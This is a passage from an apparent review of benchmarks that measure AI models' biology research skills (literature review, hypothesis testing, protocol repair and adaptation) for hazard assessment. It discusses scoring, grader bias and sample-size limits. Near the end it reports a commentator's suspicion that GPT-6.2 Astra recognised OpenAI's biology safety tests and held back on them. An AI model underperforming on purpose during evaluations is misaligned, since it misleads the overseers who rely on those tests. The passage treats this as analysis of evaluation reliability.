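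The same team tried to find questions that depend on reasoning even when a model has the knowledge. From 15,567 science questions, it kept the 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little thinking time and right with a lot. GPT-5 scored 3.0 points higher with high effort than with low effort on the full set, and 12.2 points higher on the selected questions. Human reviewers attributed 90% of a sample of wrong answers to poor reasoning. However, if thinking for longer also helps a model recall facts, as the maths experiment suggests, some of the selected questions are probably hard because the facts are difficult to recall, not because the reasoning is difficult. Others may have been selected because a model got them right by chance on its second try.

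### Invented worlds

Questions that a model can answer only by reading the accompanying documents tend to become answerable from memory as later models train on more of the web. MuSiQue, a 2021 question set, was meant to require its documents, but *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama-3.3-70B later scored above 26 out of 100 without them.

Researchers used language models to turn about 161,000 linked facts from Wikidata, an open database, into two sets of web pages. One set keeps the real names, while in the other Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The links and relationships are the same in both. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets, which the researchers call the knowledge advantage gap, therefore measures how much its memory of the real world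 helps.

A model may fail a task in an invented world because the task is too hard for it in any setting, or because it lacks its usual background knowledge. Its score on the real-world version helps distinguish these explanations by showing how hard the task is when that knowledge is available.

The team tested six models on 1,200 questions that require two to four linked facts, such as who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born. Without any documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and almost zero on questions about the invented one. When given ten documents, including all the relevant ones, they did as well on the invented world as on the real one, or slightly better. Language models can therefore reason over facts they have never seen, at least for a few steps, when given the relevant documents. This agrees with the finding that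 models trained on filtered data answer well when the prompt contains the missing abstract.

Finding the right pages was harder. When a search system fetched documents once before the model answered, the gap widened by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. The search system, which also relied on a language model, found fewer of the right pages when the names were unfamiliar.

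A navigation task gave similar results. A model had to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often in the real world. Also showing it the text of each page reduced this advantage by 9.3 points. In 48% of real-world steps with only links visible, its written reasoning mentioned people or places from outside the pages it had visited, so it was using memory to navigate. A scientist working on something new has much less relevant knowledge to recall, so tests on familiar material probably overstate how well a model would handle a novel problem.

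Gu and colleagues changed only names and dates, and deliberately kept general knowledge such as arithmetic and physical laws. This limits what their design can show about science. If a document gives water an invented name but says that it freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C, a model will still recognise it. A scientific version would need new laws as well as new names, such as an invented chemistry whose rules the model has to work out from experimental results. The team suggests changing the notation in mathematics or the names of software libraries in programming, but has not built a test of experimental science.

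### Harmless tests and longer projects

Invented worlds are the safest of these designs for hazard testing. A tester could make up organisms and materials, describe them in documents, and ask a model to explain an odd result or choose the next experiment. A leak would do no harm because the facts would be false. However, the tester would have to invent the facts from scratch, because if real hazardous facts were only renamed, somebody could work out the originals.

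Both problems in a matched pair can also be harmless, such as a question about brewing and one about soil. Such pairs would test whether a skill carries over between fields without involving a dangerous one. Supplying the facts is easy in ordinary science but awkward in weapons-relevant science, because the test would contain the information that developers want to keep from users. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by removing weapon science from their questions, along with other subjects outside mainstream science.

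A developer can apply rating scales to a secret hazard test it already has and publish only the ratings, which the other designs don't allow. If a test of laboratory troubleshooting turned out to require much specialist knowledge and little reasoning, a high score would be poor evidence of research ability. To do this well, the rating method needs new scales, at least for experimental design and for choosing between rival explanations.

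All of this would still cover only short tasks. IsoSci's problems take three to five steps, the questions in the invented world need at most four linked facts, and the other tests consist mostly of separate questions with known answers. A research project can take weeks, and its answer may be unknown at the start.

Matching two problems becomes much harder as they get longer. If each step in one problem has a 98% chance of having a true counterpart in the other, a pair of four-step problems would match at every step 92% of the time, but a pair of 100-step projects would do so only 13% of the time. Detecting a gain of a few percentage points can also take hundreds of problems, which is practical when each takes a minute but hardly possible when each takes a month.

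A model also gains knowledge during a long project. It reads a paper, runs an analysis and uses the result in its next step, so after a few days its knowledge depends on how well it has reasoned. A tester could give two models the same documents about an invented science and compare what each had established after several weeks. This would remove most of the initial advantage from stored knowledge, but the final scores would still reflect both reasoning and what the models had learned during the test.

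## How hypothesis generation, experimental design and literature review are tested

Tests of the individual research skills are messier than the designs above because they try to resemble a scientist's everyday work. A model's stored knowledge helps with all of them, and they are also harder to mark. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* points out that scientists, unlike doctors and lawyers, don't have to pass standard exams, and that biologists often have several right ways to answer the same question. Literature review is the easiest skill to mark because some document contains the answer, while hypothesis generation is the hardest because there may be no known answer yet.

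### Literature review

LAB-Bench, released in 2024, was one of the first broad sets of questions about practical biology research. Its multiple-choice questions covered finding papers, reading figures, looking up database entries, troubleshooting protocols and planning DNA cloning. Models have since come close to full marks on some parts and have passed humans on cloning, although the team attaches caveats to how it measured the human score.

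*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced its predecessor with 1,912 harder tasks, 1,287 of them about literature. In a typical literature task, a model has to find a particular paper, patent or clinical trial and answer a question about it in free text. People with or studying for doctorates in biology or related fields wrote most of these questions, and the team told them to make sure no other source gave the answer. The benchmark's public software marks each part with either a language model or a program that applies fixed rules.

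The questions about figures and tables come in three versions. In the first, the model is given the figure or table. In the second, it is given the whole paper and has to locate the figure or table, and in the third it has to find the paper too. Comparing the scores shows which step lowers performance. Models did well when given the right figure, and even better when given the right table. They did worse when they had to locate the figure or table in a paper, and worse again when they also had to find the paper.

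Web search and the ability to run code helped models a lot in finding papers, patents and trials. Models still struggled with specialised databases and with papers' supplementary files, which often contain detailed experimental methods. A model that is good at finding a paper's main claim may therefore still be poor at finding out exactly how the researchers did the work.

The models that Laurent and colleagues tested scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Some of that drop comes from the format. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options to choose from, but about 60% with none. A developer who set a threshold at 65% would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model from the two formats.

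Another 150 tasks test how well a model judges evidence. The team based them on 100 systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question and discard the unsuitable ones. The model is told that experts discarded a certain study and has to explain why. This takes more judgement than looking up a number, but the task can't show whether the model would have noticed the problem without that hint. A model with web access might also find the review, which contains the experts' reasons.

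Most LABBench2 questions depend on a single source, so a model could do very well without being able to combine papers that each hold part of the answer, as Swanson did when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. The results also compare models with one another, not with biologists. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models had overtaken by the end of 2026.

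### Marking a free answer

Experimental design questions rarely have one right answer, so testers mark responses with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain and how many points each item earns. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) uses rubrics to mark 750 tasks in seven kinds of work, including analysis, experimental design and troubleshooting. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or drug industry. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* explains that the criteria cover justification, caveats and level of detail as well as the answer itself.

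One published example gives the model data on gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. The model has to sort the spots on the slice into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted therapies. The rubric has 76 points: 30 for the groups, 21 for identifying proteins that a drug could target, and 25 for the treatment advice. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points. A model that got full marks for the groups and proteins but gave no treatment advice would get 51 points, or 67%, and fail.

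In the same example, a good answer can lose points. The task asks for one or two therapies, but the rubric awards points for naming five possible targets. A model that discussed only the two targets recommended in the rubric, and got everything about them right, would lose 15 points and score 80%. It would still pass, but the reviewers were supposed to remove requirements that weren't in the question.

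Liu and colleagues tested five models, which could browse the web but had only one chance to answer.

| Model | Average rubric score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

The average scores are much higher than the pass rates because models often earn partial credit. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. A partly correct answer could be very useful to an expert, who can spot the missing constraint or the wrong calculation, but a novice might not notice the error. This difference matters a great deal for uplift, and neither column shows it.

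Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0% for version 5.5. The tasks are probably LifeSciBench, and the figures are probably pass rates, since the earlier GPT-Rosalind already averaged 57.6% by rubric score. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the scores are from the highest reasoning budget it tested. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI added no biology training for this version, so the gain probably comes mostly from a better general-purpose model. This is some evidence that biology research skill rises with general ability.

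LifeSciBench is weaker as a measure of experimental design because its design category also includes designing molecules and DNA constructs, which requires getting long strings of letters exactly right. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by 7.9 points on criteria about designing experiments but by only 0.1 points on criteria about constructing exact outputs, so a single design score would mix two abilities that improve at different rates. OpenAI also built the test, and its own model ranked first. OpenAI compared models only with one another, so it's unclear from these results whether a 36.1% pass rate is better or worse than a working scientist would achieve.

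### Designs that produce data

A rubric measures how well an experimental design matches what the rubric's writer considers good. Because nobody runs the experiment, graders may give a low score to an unusual design that would have worked or a high score to a conventional one with a hidden flaw.

Simulations partly solve this problem. A model chooses an experiment, receives data from a simulated system, and uses the data to choose the next one, while the tester knows how the system works. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, SciGym, in which models study simulated biological systems. The Vals Science Index includes similar tasks, and OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score so far. Interactive tests come closer to Adam's work on yeast, where the value of an experiment depended on how well it separated rival hypotheses. However, they are only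 as realistic as the simulation, which leaves out problems such as contaminated cultures unless a programmer included them.

Testers can also give the model the data and mark only the final result. *GeneBench-Pro* has 129 problems in which a model must make a series of analytical decisions, and a plausible but wrong choice at any step affects the rest of the analysis. Marking only the result is objective, but a model that makes four good choices and one bad one may get no credit. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 succeeded on 37.7% of single attempts at a genomic analysis test, compared with 16.7% for version 5.5.

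### What scientists actually request

Real requests are often vaguer than the tidy problems test writers tend to set. K-Dense, a company that sells an AI research service, took a random sample of 200 of the roughly 18,000 sessions on its platform and kept the first message of each, with any attached files. It dropped every request that any of the nine tested models did not complete, which left 178. Brueckner and colleagues explain that this keeps the comparison fair because every model is compared on the same tasks. But models decline some requests on safety grounds, so the remaining sample probably contains less work close to hazardous subjects.

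These requests have no reference answers, so three language models scored each piece of work on eight qualities, such as scientific accuracy and communication, without being told which model had done it. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. These judges could open the files a model had produced, which matters because 47.9% of runs produced none.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04 (95% confidence interval 7.80 to 8.23), but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first. The judges broadly agreed on the order of the nine models but not on how good the work was. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models averaged at least 8. A developer that set a capability threshold at 8 could therefore decide whether a model had crossed it by choosing the judge.

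All nine models scored lower for scientific accuracy (6.22 on average) than for communication (7.33). The most common fault was claiming more than the work supported, which the judges recorded in 31.4% of their assessments. A well-written answer is therefore poor evidence of good science, especially for users who can't check it. Brueckner and colleagues chose the "acceptable" score of 8 without measuring how human experts would score on the same tasks.

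### Predicting unpublished results

OpenAI's Bio-Probe tests how well a model judges hypotheses. According to the passages Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 system card, seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. The model reads a description of each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test. Someone working on a novel threat would face the same decision, and good predictions would help them avoid failed experiments.

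If the results were public, a model might predict them correctly by recalling them from its training data or finding them with a search. Bio-Probe's use of unpublished results largely rules this out, unless somebody has mentioned them in a talk or another laboratory has published something similar. A model with more background knowledge of the field will still usually make better predictions.

Testers can score probability estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives a hypothesis an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the experiment supports it and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, while a simple count of right and wrong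 predictions treats them the same.

Even so, 21 results are very few. Suppose that a model's estimate is on the right side of 50% for 14 of them, a score of 66.7%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.667 ± 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 21) = 0.667 ± 0.202

or about 47% to 87%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 45% to 83%. The model might be guessing, or it might be right more than four times out of five. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, OpenAI would need about 340 results.

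The uncertainty is probably greater, because the 21 results come from only seven people. If each person supplied three, and results from the same laboratory have a correlation of 0.3, the 21 carry about as much information as 13 independent results. The margin in the example then grows from 20 points to about 26. Running the model many times on each experiment makes its average estimate more stable but doesn't increase the number of experiments.

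Comparing two models is no easier. Suppose a newer model gets the same 14 right and three more, for a score of 81%. The two models differ on only three experiments, and if they were equally good, one or the other would still do better on all three a quarter of the time.

A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because scientists tend to test hypotheses they already believe, and a model that always predicted success might score quite well. OpenAI could ask biologists from other laboratories to forecast the same 21 results, to show how much a trained person can predict from the same description.

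thezvi finds that biology scores fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on the tests OpenAI uses for its High level and rose slightly overall on those it uses for its Critical level. A test with 21 items couldn't detect changes that small. Outside evaluators disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements in a simulation where the model designed and carried out several weeks of laboratory work.

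### Grading novelty

Bio-Probe gives the model its hypotheses, so it cannot measure hypothesis generation. EUREKA-Bench comes closer because the model has to invent a method. Turner's extracts describe tasks in which the model writes a program to predict something biological, such as how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus infects. OpenAI measures how accurately the program predicts held-back results and separately grades how novel the approach is.

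Scoring accuracy and novelty separately makes sense because each is easy to raise on its own. A model could get high accuracy by using a standard method carefully, or high novelty with a strange method that doesn't work. If OpenAI averaged the scores, either result might look moderately creative. But OpenAI still has to decide how much novelty should count when a new method is slightly worse than the standard one, as early versions of good ideas often are.

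Novelty is harder to grade than accuracy, which has a definite answer, because it depends on what other people have already done. A grader may think an approach is new because they missed the paper that introduced it, or may recognise every component and overlook that the combination is new. Swanson's hypothesis would have been difficult to grade because each part was already in print. A novelty score also goes out of date, since an approach that is new when graded may be in a textbook two years later.

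Using a model as the grader would be cheaper but may not be more reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was poor at judging novelty and overrated small variations on existing work. If a grader shares that weakness, a model that produces small variations will look more original than it is. Human experts can do better in their own specialities, but they may disagree about what counts as novel, and checking the literature for each answer takes a long time.

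Hypothesis generation is therefore the least well measured of the three skills, even though developers' next biological thresholds depend largely on originality. LABBench2 and LifeSciBench each have hundreds of tasks and fairly clear marking, whereas OpenAI describes both Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench as exploratory. EUREKA-Bench also covers only computational biology, where a program can check within minutes or hours whether an idea works, so it can't show whether a model would have a good idea about an experiment that takes a month.

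### Open-ended research

A more direct test would be to give agents a real, unpublished research question and ask the people who know it best to judge the result. Agents could do all the engineering on two such questions, and the researchers who posed them could still reject both results.

That would suggest the agents were better at carrying out research than at producing conclusions that specialists accept. Here too, using unpublished questions would protect against agents recalling the answers. The researchers would be in a good position to find mistakes, though they might also prefer answers that resembled their own.

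Two projects would provide even less evidence than 21 predictions. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22), so two failures wouldn't rule out a fairly capable agent. Testers could add projects most easily in fields where an agent can run every experiment on a computer. In much of biology, testing would take far longer because someone would have to check the agents' conclusions in a lab.

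## How protocol planning and adaptation are tested

Tests are easier to build from protocols than from hypotheses, because a published protocol records at least one way of doing the work. A tester can scramble its steps, plant an error in it, withhold it and ask for a new one, or ask a model to adapt it for another purpose. These tasks get harder in roughly that order, and the hardest test is a simulated laboratory where the model must also carry out its own plan. Scores don't fall in the same order, though, because some tests give partial credit and others don't.

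### Ordering steps and spotting errors

In the simplest test, a model must put the shuffled steps of a protocol in the correct order. BioProBench, a large 2025 collection of biology protocol tasks, includes such questions. Random guessing rarely works, since five steps can be arranged in 120 ways, but the wording often reveals the order. For example, an instruction to wash the labelled cells must come after the instruction to label them, and a model can work that out without knowing why the cells need washing.

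Early tests of protocol planning and troubleshooting used several formats. BioPlanner (2023) had models write protocol plans as simplified computer code so that software could mark them against the original. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench (2024), used multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting. BioLP-bench, also from 2024, put one critical mistake into a protocol and asked the model which step was responsible, which requires understanding the protocol. BioProBench then combined step ordering, error correction and protocol writing. Brueckner and colleagues place these tests between exam questions, which measure what a model knows, and newer tests that mark work a model has done.

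Multiple-choice questions make models look better at troubleshooting than they are, partly because models can guess correctly and partly because the options narrow the search. Suppose a protocol wrongly specifies 4 °C for cells that need 37 °C, and the cells don't grow. If the options are to raise the temperature, add nutrients, shake the flask faster or wait longer, the model has only four changes to compare. A scientist in the lab has no such list and may have to reconsider every step. LABBench2 therefore requires free-text answers to its protocol questions.

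Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further in *LabCompiler* by asking models to repair the protocol. They made 2,000 faulty protocols, with four kinds of error, by altering one thing in each validated public protocol they used. The model had to name the kind of error and correct it without changing the rest of the protocol. Two language models gave each repair 2 points if it fully fixed the error, 1 if it partly did and 0 otherwise, and the team converted the averages to a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows the team's own repair system, also called LabCompiler.

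| Planted error | Claude Opus 5, kind of error named | Claude Opus 5, repair score | LabCompiler with memory, repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary step is missing | 78.4% | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| An amount or instruction is vague | 47.4% | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| A setting or ingredient is wrong | 79.4% | 61.2 | 63.9 |
| Two distant steps disagree | 54.4% | 56.2 | 72.4 |

When a protocol was missing a step, Claude Opus 5 usually identified the error as a missing step but seldom supplied the right step. Partial repairs earn half marks, so it fully repaired at most about 39% of these protocols. A test that asked only for the type of error would have given the model a score twice as high.

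The low scores for vague instructions are harder to interpret. In the team's example, "500 µL of PBS" (a common salt solution) becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer". The original amount can't always be worked out from the rest of the protocol, so a careful scientist might ask the author. LabCompiler itself leaves such gaps for a person to fill when there isn't enough evidence. But the judges compared each repair with the original, so a model that asked would probably have lost marks.

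LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which averaged 35.9 for repairs when it worked alone. Li and colleagues had LabCompiler check each repair against the faulty protocol and revise it up to 12 times, which raised the average to 46.9. Adding a memory of lessons from 100 practice protocols for each kind of error raised it to 54.0, compared with 45.4 for Claude Opus 5 alone. The underlying model was the same throughout, so a developer that tests only the bare model may underestimate what a user could get from it with a few hundred examples.

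Some of that gain came from practising on the same four kinds of error. But the memory also helped with errors that nobody had planted. The team collected 259 protocols in which experts had found and corrected real mistakes, all written by entrants to iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. On these, the repair score rose from 39.5 for the model alone to 55.5 with the memory.

Every protocol that Li and colleagues altered contains an error, so their scores don't measure how often a model would make unnecessary corrections to a sound protocol. This matters in a laboratory, where the protocol may be fine and an experiment can fail because of a contaminated sample.

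### Writing a protocol that works

Writing a protocol from scratch is harder because each choice limits the later ones. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with molecular cloning, the routine work of cutting and joining pieces of DNA to make a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that cells can copy). Most of the team works for Benchling, a laboratory software company. Fifty of the 65 tasks come from laboratory notebooks on its platform, and the other 15 from published studies.

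In the 50 notebook tasks, the model receives a description of the plasmid that a scientist wants and an inventory of up to eight starting plasmids. It writes a protocol in a special language with 42 operations, and a simulator runs it. The model passes only if the result is a single isolated product that matches a hidden target sequence. Any method that achieves this gets full marks, even an unusual one.

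GPT-6 Astra did best, passing only 27.0% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 came next with 19.0%. Failed protocols often contained a lot of correct work but went wrong on a few decisions. For instance, models chose short pieces of DNA that would each have worked alone but not as a pair, or did not account for the fact that the ends of a cut plasmid can rejoin before anything is inserted. Sivakumar and colleagues say a molecular biologist would ordinarily anticipate such mistakes.

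Each model had ten attempts at each task, and Astra solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. If its average success rate of 27% had applied to every task, it would have solved about 48 (1 − 0.73¹⁰ is 95.7%). Its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, and repeated attempts helped less than the average suggests. A user also has to know which attempt succeeded. The simulator shows this immediately, but in a laboratory a cloning error may go unnoticed for days or weeks.

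The other 15 tasks start from a scientific question, and the model has to decide what to build. One concerns ribosomes, the parts of a cell that read genetic instructions three letters at a time to make proteins. Ribosomes sometimes continue past a stop signal, and the scientist wants to know which three letters they read next. The model has to design the smallest set of DNA constructs needed to find out.

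The experiment places the instructions for firefly luciferase, an enzyme that produces light, after the stop signal. A reference construct shows how much light to expect. Three more constructs shift the enzyme's instructions by zero, one or two letters, so the one that glows shows how the ribosomes are reading. Eight models submitted 39 sets of constructs, and 38 of those sets included all four of these constructs, correctly built.

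All 39 failed because they did not rule out another explanation for a glow, which is that ribosomes might stop at the stop signal and then start again further along. A fifth construct, with a second stop signal that closes off the firefly instructions, would have distinguished between the two explanations. No model included it, although several mentioned a possible restart in their written answers. The models missed a step in experimental design, and nearly all these answers would have received full marks on a test of DNA editing alone.

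One task asked for the smallest set of constructs that could settle a discrepancy. Four were enough, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two highest scorers overall, designed eight every time and always failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came last overall, passed three times out of five. The test's 15 tasks are too few to measure this kind of judgement precisely. Astra passed 42.7% of its attempts at them, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.7% to 64.0%.

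### Changing a protocol for a new purpose

Scientists usually have to adapt even a suitable published protocol. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from changes that scientists had actually made. The team, all from Benchling, compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had edited on the company's platform for their own experiments, and turned the differences into questions. At least two scientists with doctorates and three years' experience reviewed each task, and the team kept the 149 that the reviewers rated highly.

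The model sees the published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist might ask it. It can search the web and answers in free text. Each rubric covers the effects of the change on later steps as well as the change itself. A grading model gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and each item has a weight for its importance:

score = (sum of weight × points) ÷ (sum of weight × 2)

In an invented example, a scientist wants to adapt a protocol for growing yeast in a flask to a plate of tiny wells. The rubric might give weight 3 to reducing all the volumes consistently, weight 2 to dealing with evaporation from the outer wells, and weight 1 to recording the type of plate. A model that gets the volumes right (2 points), mentions evaporation but offers no remedy (1 point) and omits the plate type (0 points) scores (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 12, or 66.7%. That is above any model's average on the real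 test, but the experiment might still fail because the outer wells dried out.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Each model attempted each task ten times, so the team could also calculate how each would score if someone always picked the best of its ten answers.

| Model | Average attempt | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
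| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |

Kimi K3 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol in the last column because its answers vary more. An experienced scientist might benefit from that variety and could get considerably more from the model than its score suggests. A novice who can't tell which answers are better, and picks one at random, would on average get no more than the score suggests.

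The scores also depend on how much credit a test gives for partly correct work. Kimi K3 scored 45.7% on this Benchling test but only 8.8% on Benchling's cloning tasks, where most of the marks were all or nothing. The tasks, tools and settings differed too, so marking doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a developer couldn't apply the same percentage threshold to both tests.

The grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also one of the nine models tested. As a check, Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks. They report no significant difference between the graders, but their figures show that Opus scored all nine models higher, by 5.7 points on average, and that none of the nine confidence intervals included zero. Opus raised its own score most, by 10.6 points. This may be favouritism, or better answers may have more borderline items for a lenient grader to accept. The order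 of the top five models stayed the same.

Refusals and formatting errors scored zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of these harmless requests, and its score of 34.1% would be about 36.7% on the ones it answered. GLM 5.2 formatted 12.1% of its answers badly, and its score of 36.9% would be about 42% without them. Scoring these failures as zero is reasonable for measuring a product's usefulness, but in hazard testing it understates a model's ability, because a determined user can ask again or fix the format.

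The change a scientist made to a protocol is not always the best one, because the laboratory may have lacked an ingredient or instrument. A model that suggests something better could lose marks because the rubric follows what the scientist did. Expert reviewers checked that the rubrics were scientifically accurate, which removes outright mistakes but doesn't ensure that every good alternative earns credit. Benchling also has a commercial interest in showing that records on its platform make good tests.

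Sivakumar and colleagues report that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from results and worse on tasks that require tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer. This fits the argument that practical skill is the harder part to get from a model. The gap may also come from the rubrics, since a model is most likely to disagree with one scientist's choice when several choices are reasonable.

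All 149 tasks started with a real change to a protocol, but only 14 are mainly about specifying a changed procedure. The largest groups are checking a plan for gaps (38 tasks), interpreting measurements (35) and troubleshooting (29), and another 23 are mainly about keeping records. A high overall score is therefore evidence of several skills, and 14 tasks are too few to measure protocol adaptation on its own.

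The test lacks a human comparison. The team chose difficult tasks and did not let models ask what equipment was available, as a colleague normally would first. An experienced scientist under the same conditions might score 90% or 60%, which would change how to interpret the 59.2% score.

### Carrying out the work in simulation

When GPT-5 planned experiments for an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI added software checks to stop "paper experiments", which look plausible in writing but the robots can't perform.

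The second half of LabCompiler breaks a repaired protocol into standard actions, assigns each group of actions to a suitable machine or a person, and writes code for the machines. It chose the right machine or person 74.7% of the time and produced code that passed the technical checks for 63.3% of the work meant for machines. DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own scored 47.7% and 29.4% on the same measures. The checks show that a machine could run the code, but not that the experiment would succeed.

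Sequitur Research's simulation for OpenAI covered a much longer task, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. According to the passages of the GPT-6.2 system card that Turner quotes, Sequitur asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms standing in for more dangerous ones, and to design a two-stage assessment to check its first findings. The model had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once the run started.

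Sequitur found large improvements, but scores on OpenAI's own biology tests barely changed, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The model may have recognised OpenAI's tests and held back, as thezvi suspects. If so, Sequitur's long simulation with harmless organisms may have looked less like a safety test, though its results could also underestimate the model's ability.

A simpler possible explanation is better recovery from mistakes. Suppose a project has 40 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the project 12.9% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). If a newer model makes just as many mistakes but notices and fixes half of them, its success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and it completes the project 36.3% of the time. This nearly triples the chance of finishing but would hardly show on a test of single steps. Better recovery could therefore produce a large gain in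 Sequitur's simulation and a small one elsewhere, even if the model never held back.

OpenAI has not set a level at which Sequitur's results would indicate concerning uplift. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the simulation under "additional informational assessments", separate from the tests that inform the High and Critical ratings. To set a level, OpenAI would need to decide which people to compare and know how far they get in the same simulation with and without the model. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it is more relevant to a state laboratory or a skilled insider than to a novice working alone.

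A simulation also needs rules for what happens when a model mishandles a sample. If the rules are too lenient, the model will appear to recover from mistakes that would ruin real work, and if they are too strict, it will fail because of problems that a technician would easily get around. Comparing a few simulated runs with the same work at the bench would show whether the rules are too lenient or too strict. Developers have begun to run laboratory trials of simpler work, such as one in which GPT-5 improved a cloning protocol for OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio.

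### Beyond biology

Skill at planning and adapting protocols appears fairly general within biology. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in all nine areas of BenchBench-Protocol, which range from protein purification to microscopy, and it led by 8 to 15 points in each of the six areas with more than ten tasks. The team concludes that models differ more in overall ability than in which areas they do best in. But the nine areas have a lot in common, including cells, proteins, DNA and many instruments, and only one of the 149 tasks is in chemical synthesis.

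Chemistry has some comparable tests. *LabOPBench* (2026) describes ChemReason-Bench as a test of procedural reasoning in organic synthesis with verifiable answers, and MaCBench as covering how experiments in chemistry and materials science are carried out and interpreted. In LabOPBench's own test, models judge the state of an experiment from images and other evidence, explain it and choose what to do next. The paper notes that a model can recognise that something looks wrong and still choose the wrong remedy. Similarly, models in the LabCompiler test often recognised that a step was missing but failed to supply it.

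*From Answers to States* (2026) provides the closest parallel to the cloning results. It introduces ChemCoTBench-V2, a set of 5,620 chemistry problems with fixed rules for checking the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Leading models often produced neatly organised reasoning that failed these checks, especially when they had to track how a molecule or reaction changed between steps. They were better at describing the chemistry at a single step. Models in the cloning tasks similarly made sensible individual choices but lost track of whether the resulting materials would work together. This shared weakness is some evidence of a common skill, but the chemistry problems test reasoning through reactions and don't require a model to adapt a laboratory procedure.

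Physics is harder to assess. Brueckner and colleagues list five tests of written procedure, three in biology and one in chemistry. The fifth, PhysDox, checks whether proposed protocols for measuring signals from the body are physically feasible, so it needs some physics but is still close to medicine. Their list isn't meant to be complete, so other tests may exist. None of the published results described here compares the same models on protocol adaptation across several sciences using the same style of marking.

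Such a comparison wouldn't need hazardous material. Models could adapt a yeast culture to smaller wells, a dye synthesis to a larger flask, and an optics experiment to a different light source. Each change affects later steps, for example through evaporation, excess heat or a detector that no longer responds. Testers could give every model the relevant facts to reduce the effect of stored knowledge, and have working scientists from each field attempt the same tasks. If models that did well in one field also did well in the others, even with the facts supplied, this would be good evidence that protocol adaptation is a general skill. If each model's scores varied widely between fields, its biology score would be a poor guide to its performance in chemistry or physics.

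Even a good comparison on paper would not show whether the changed protocols work. Edison Scientific, discussing the limits of LABBench2, wants future evaluations to take place in the physical laboratory.

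## Does help on paper become results in the laboratory?

A few research teams have had people act on a model's advice in a laboratory. The results depend heavily on who does the work. Models help novices a lot with biology problems at a computer, but the one large randomised trial of laboratory work found little or no benefit for novices. Trained scientists have turned models' suggestions into large measured improvements, but their projects had no control group doing the same work without a model, so it is unclear how much the model added.

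### Novices at a computer

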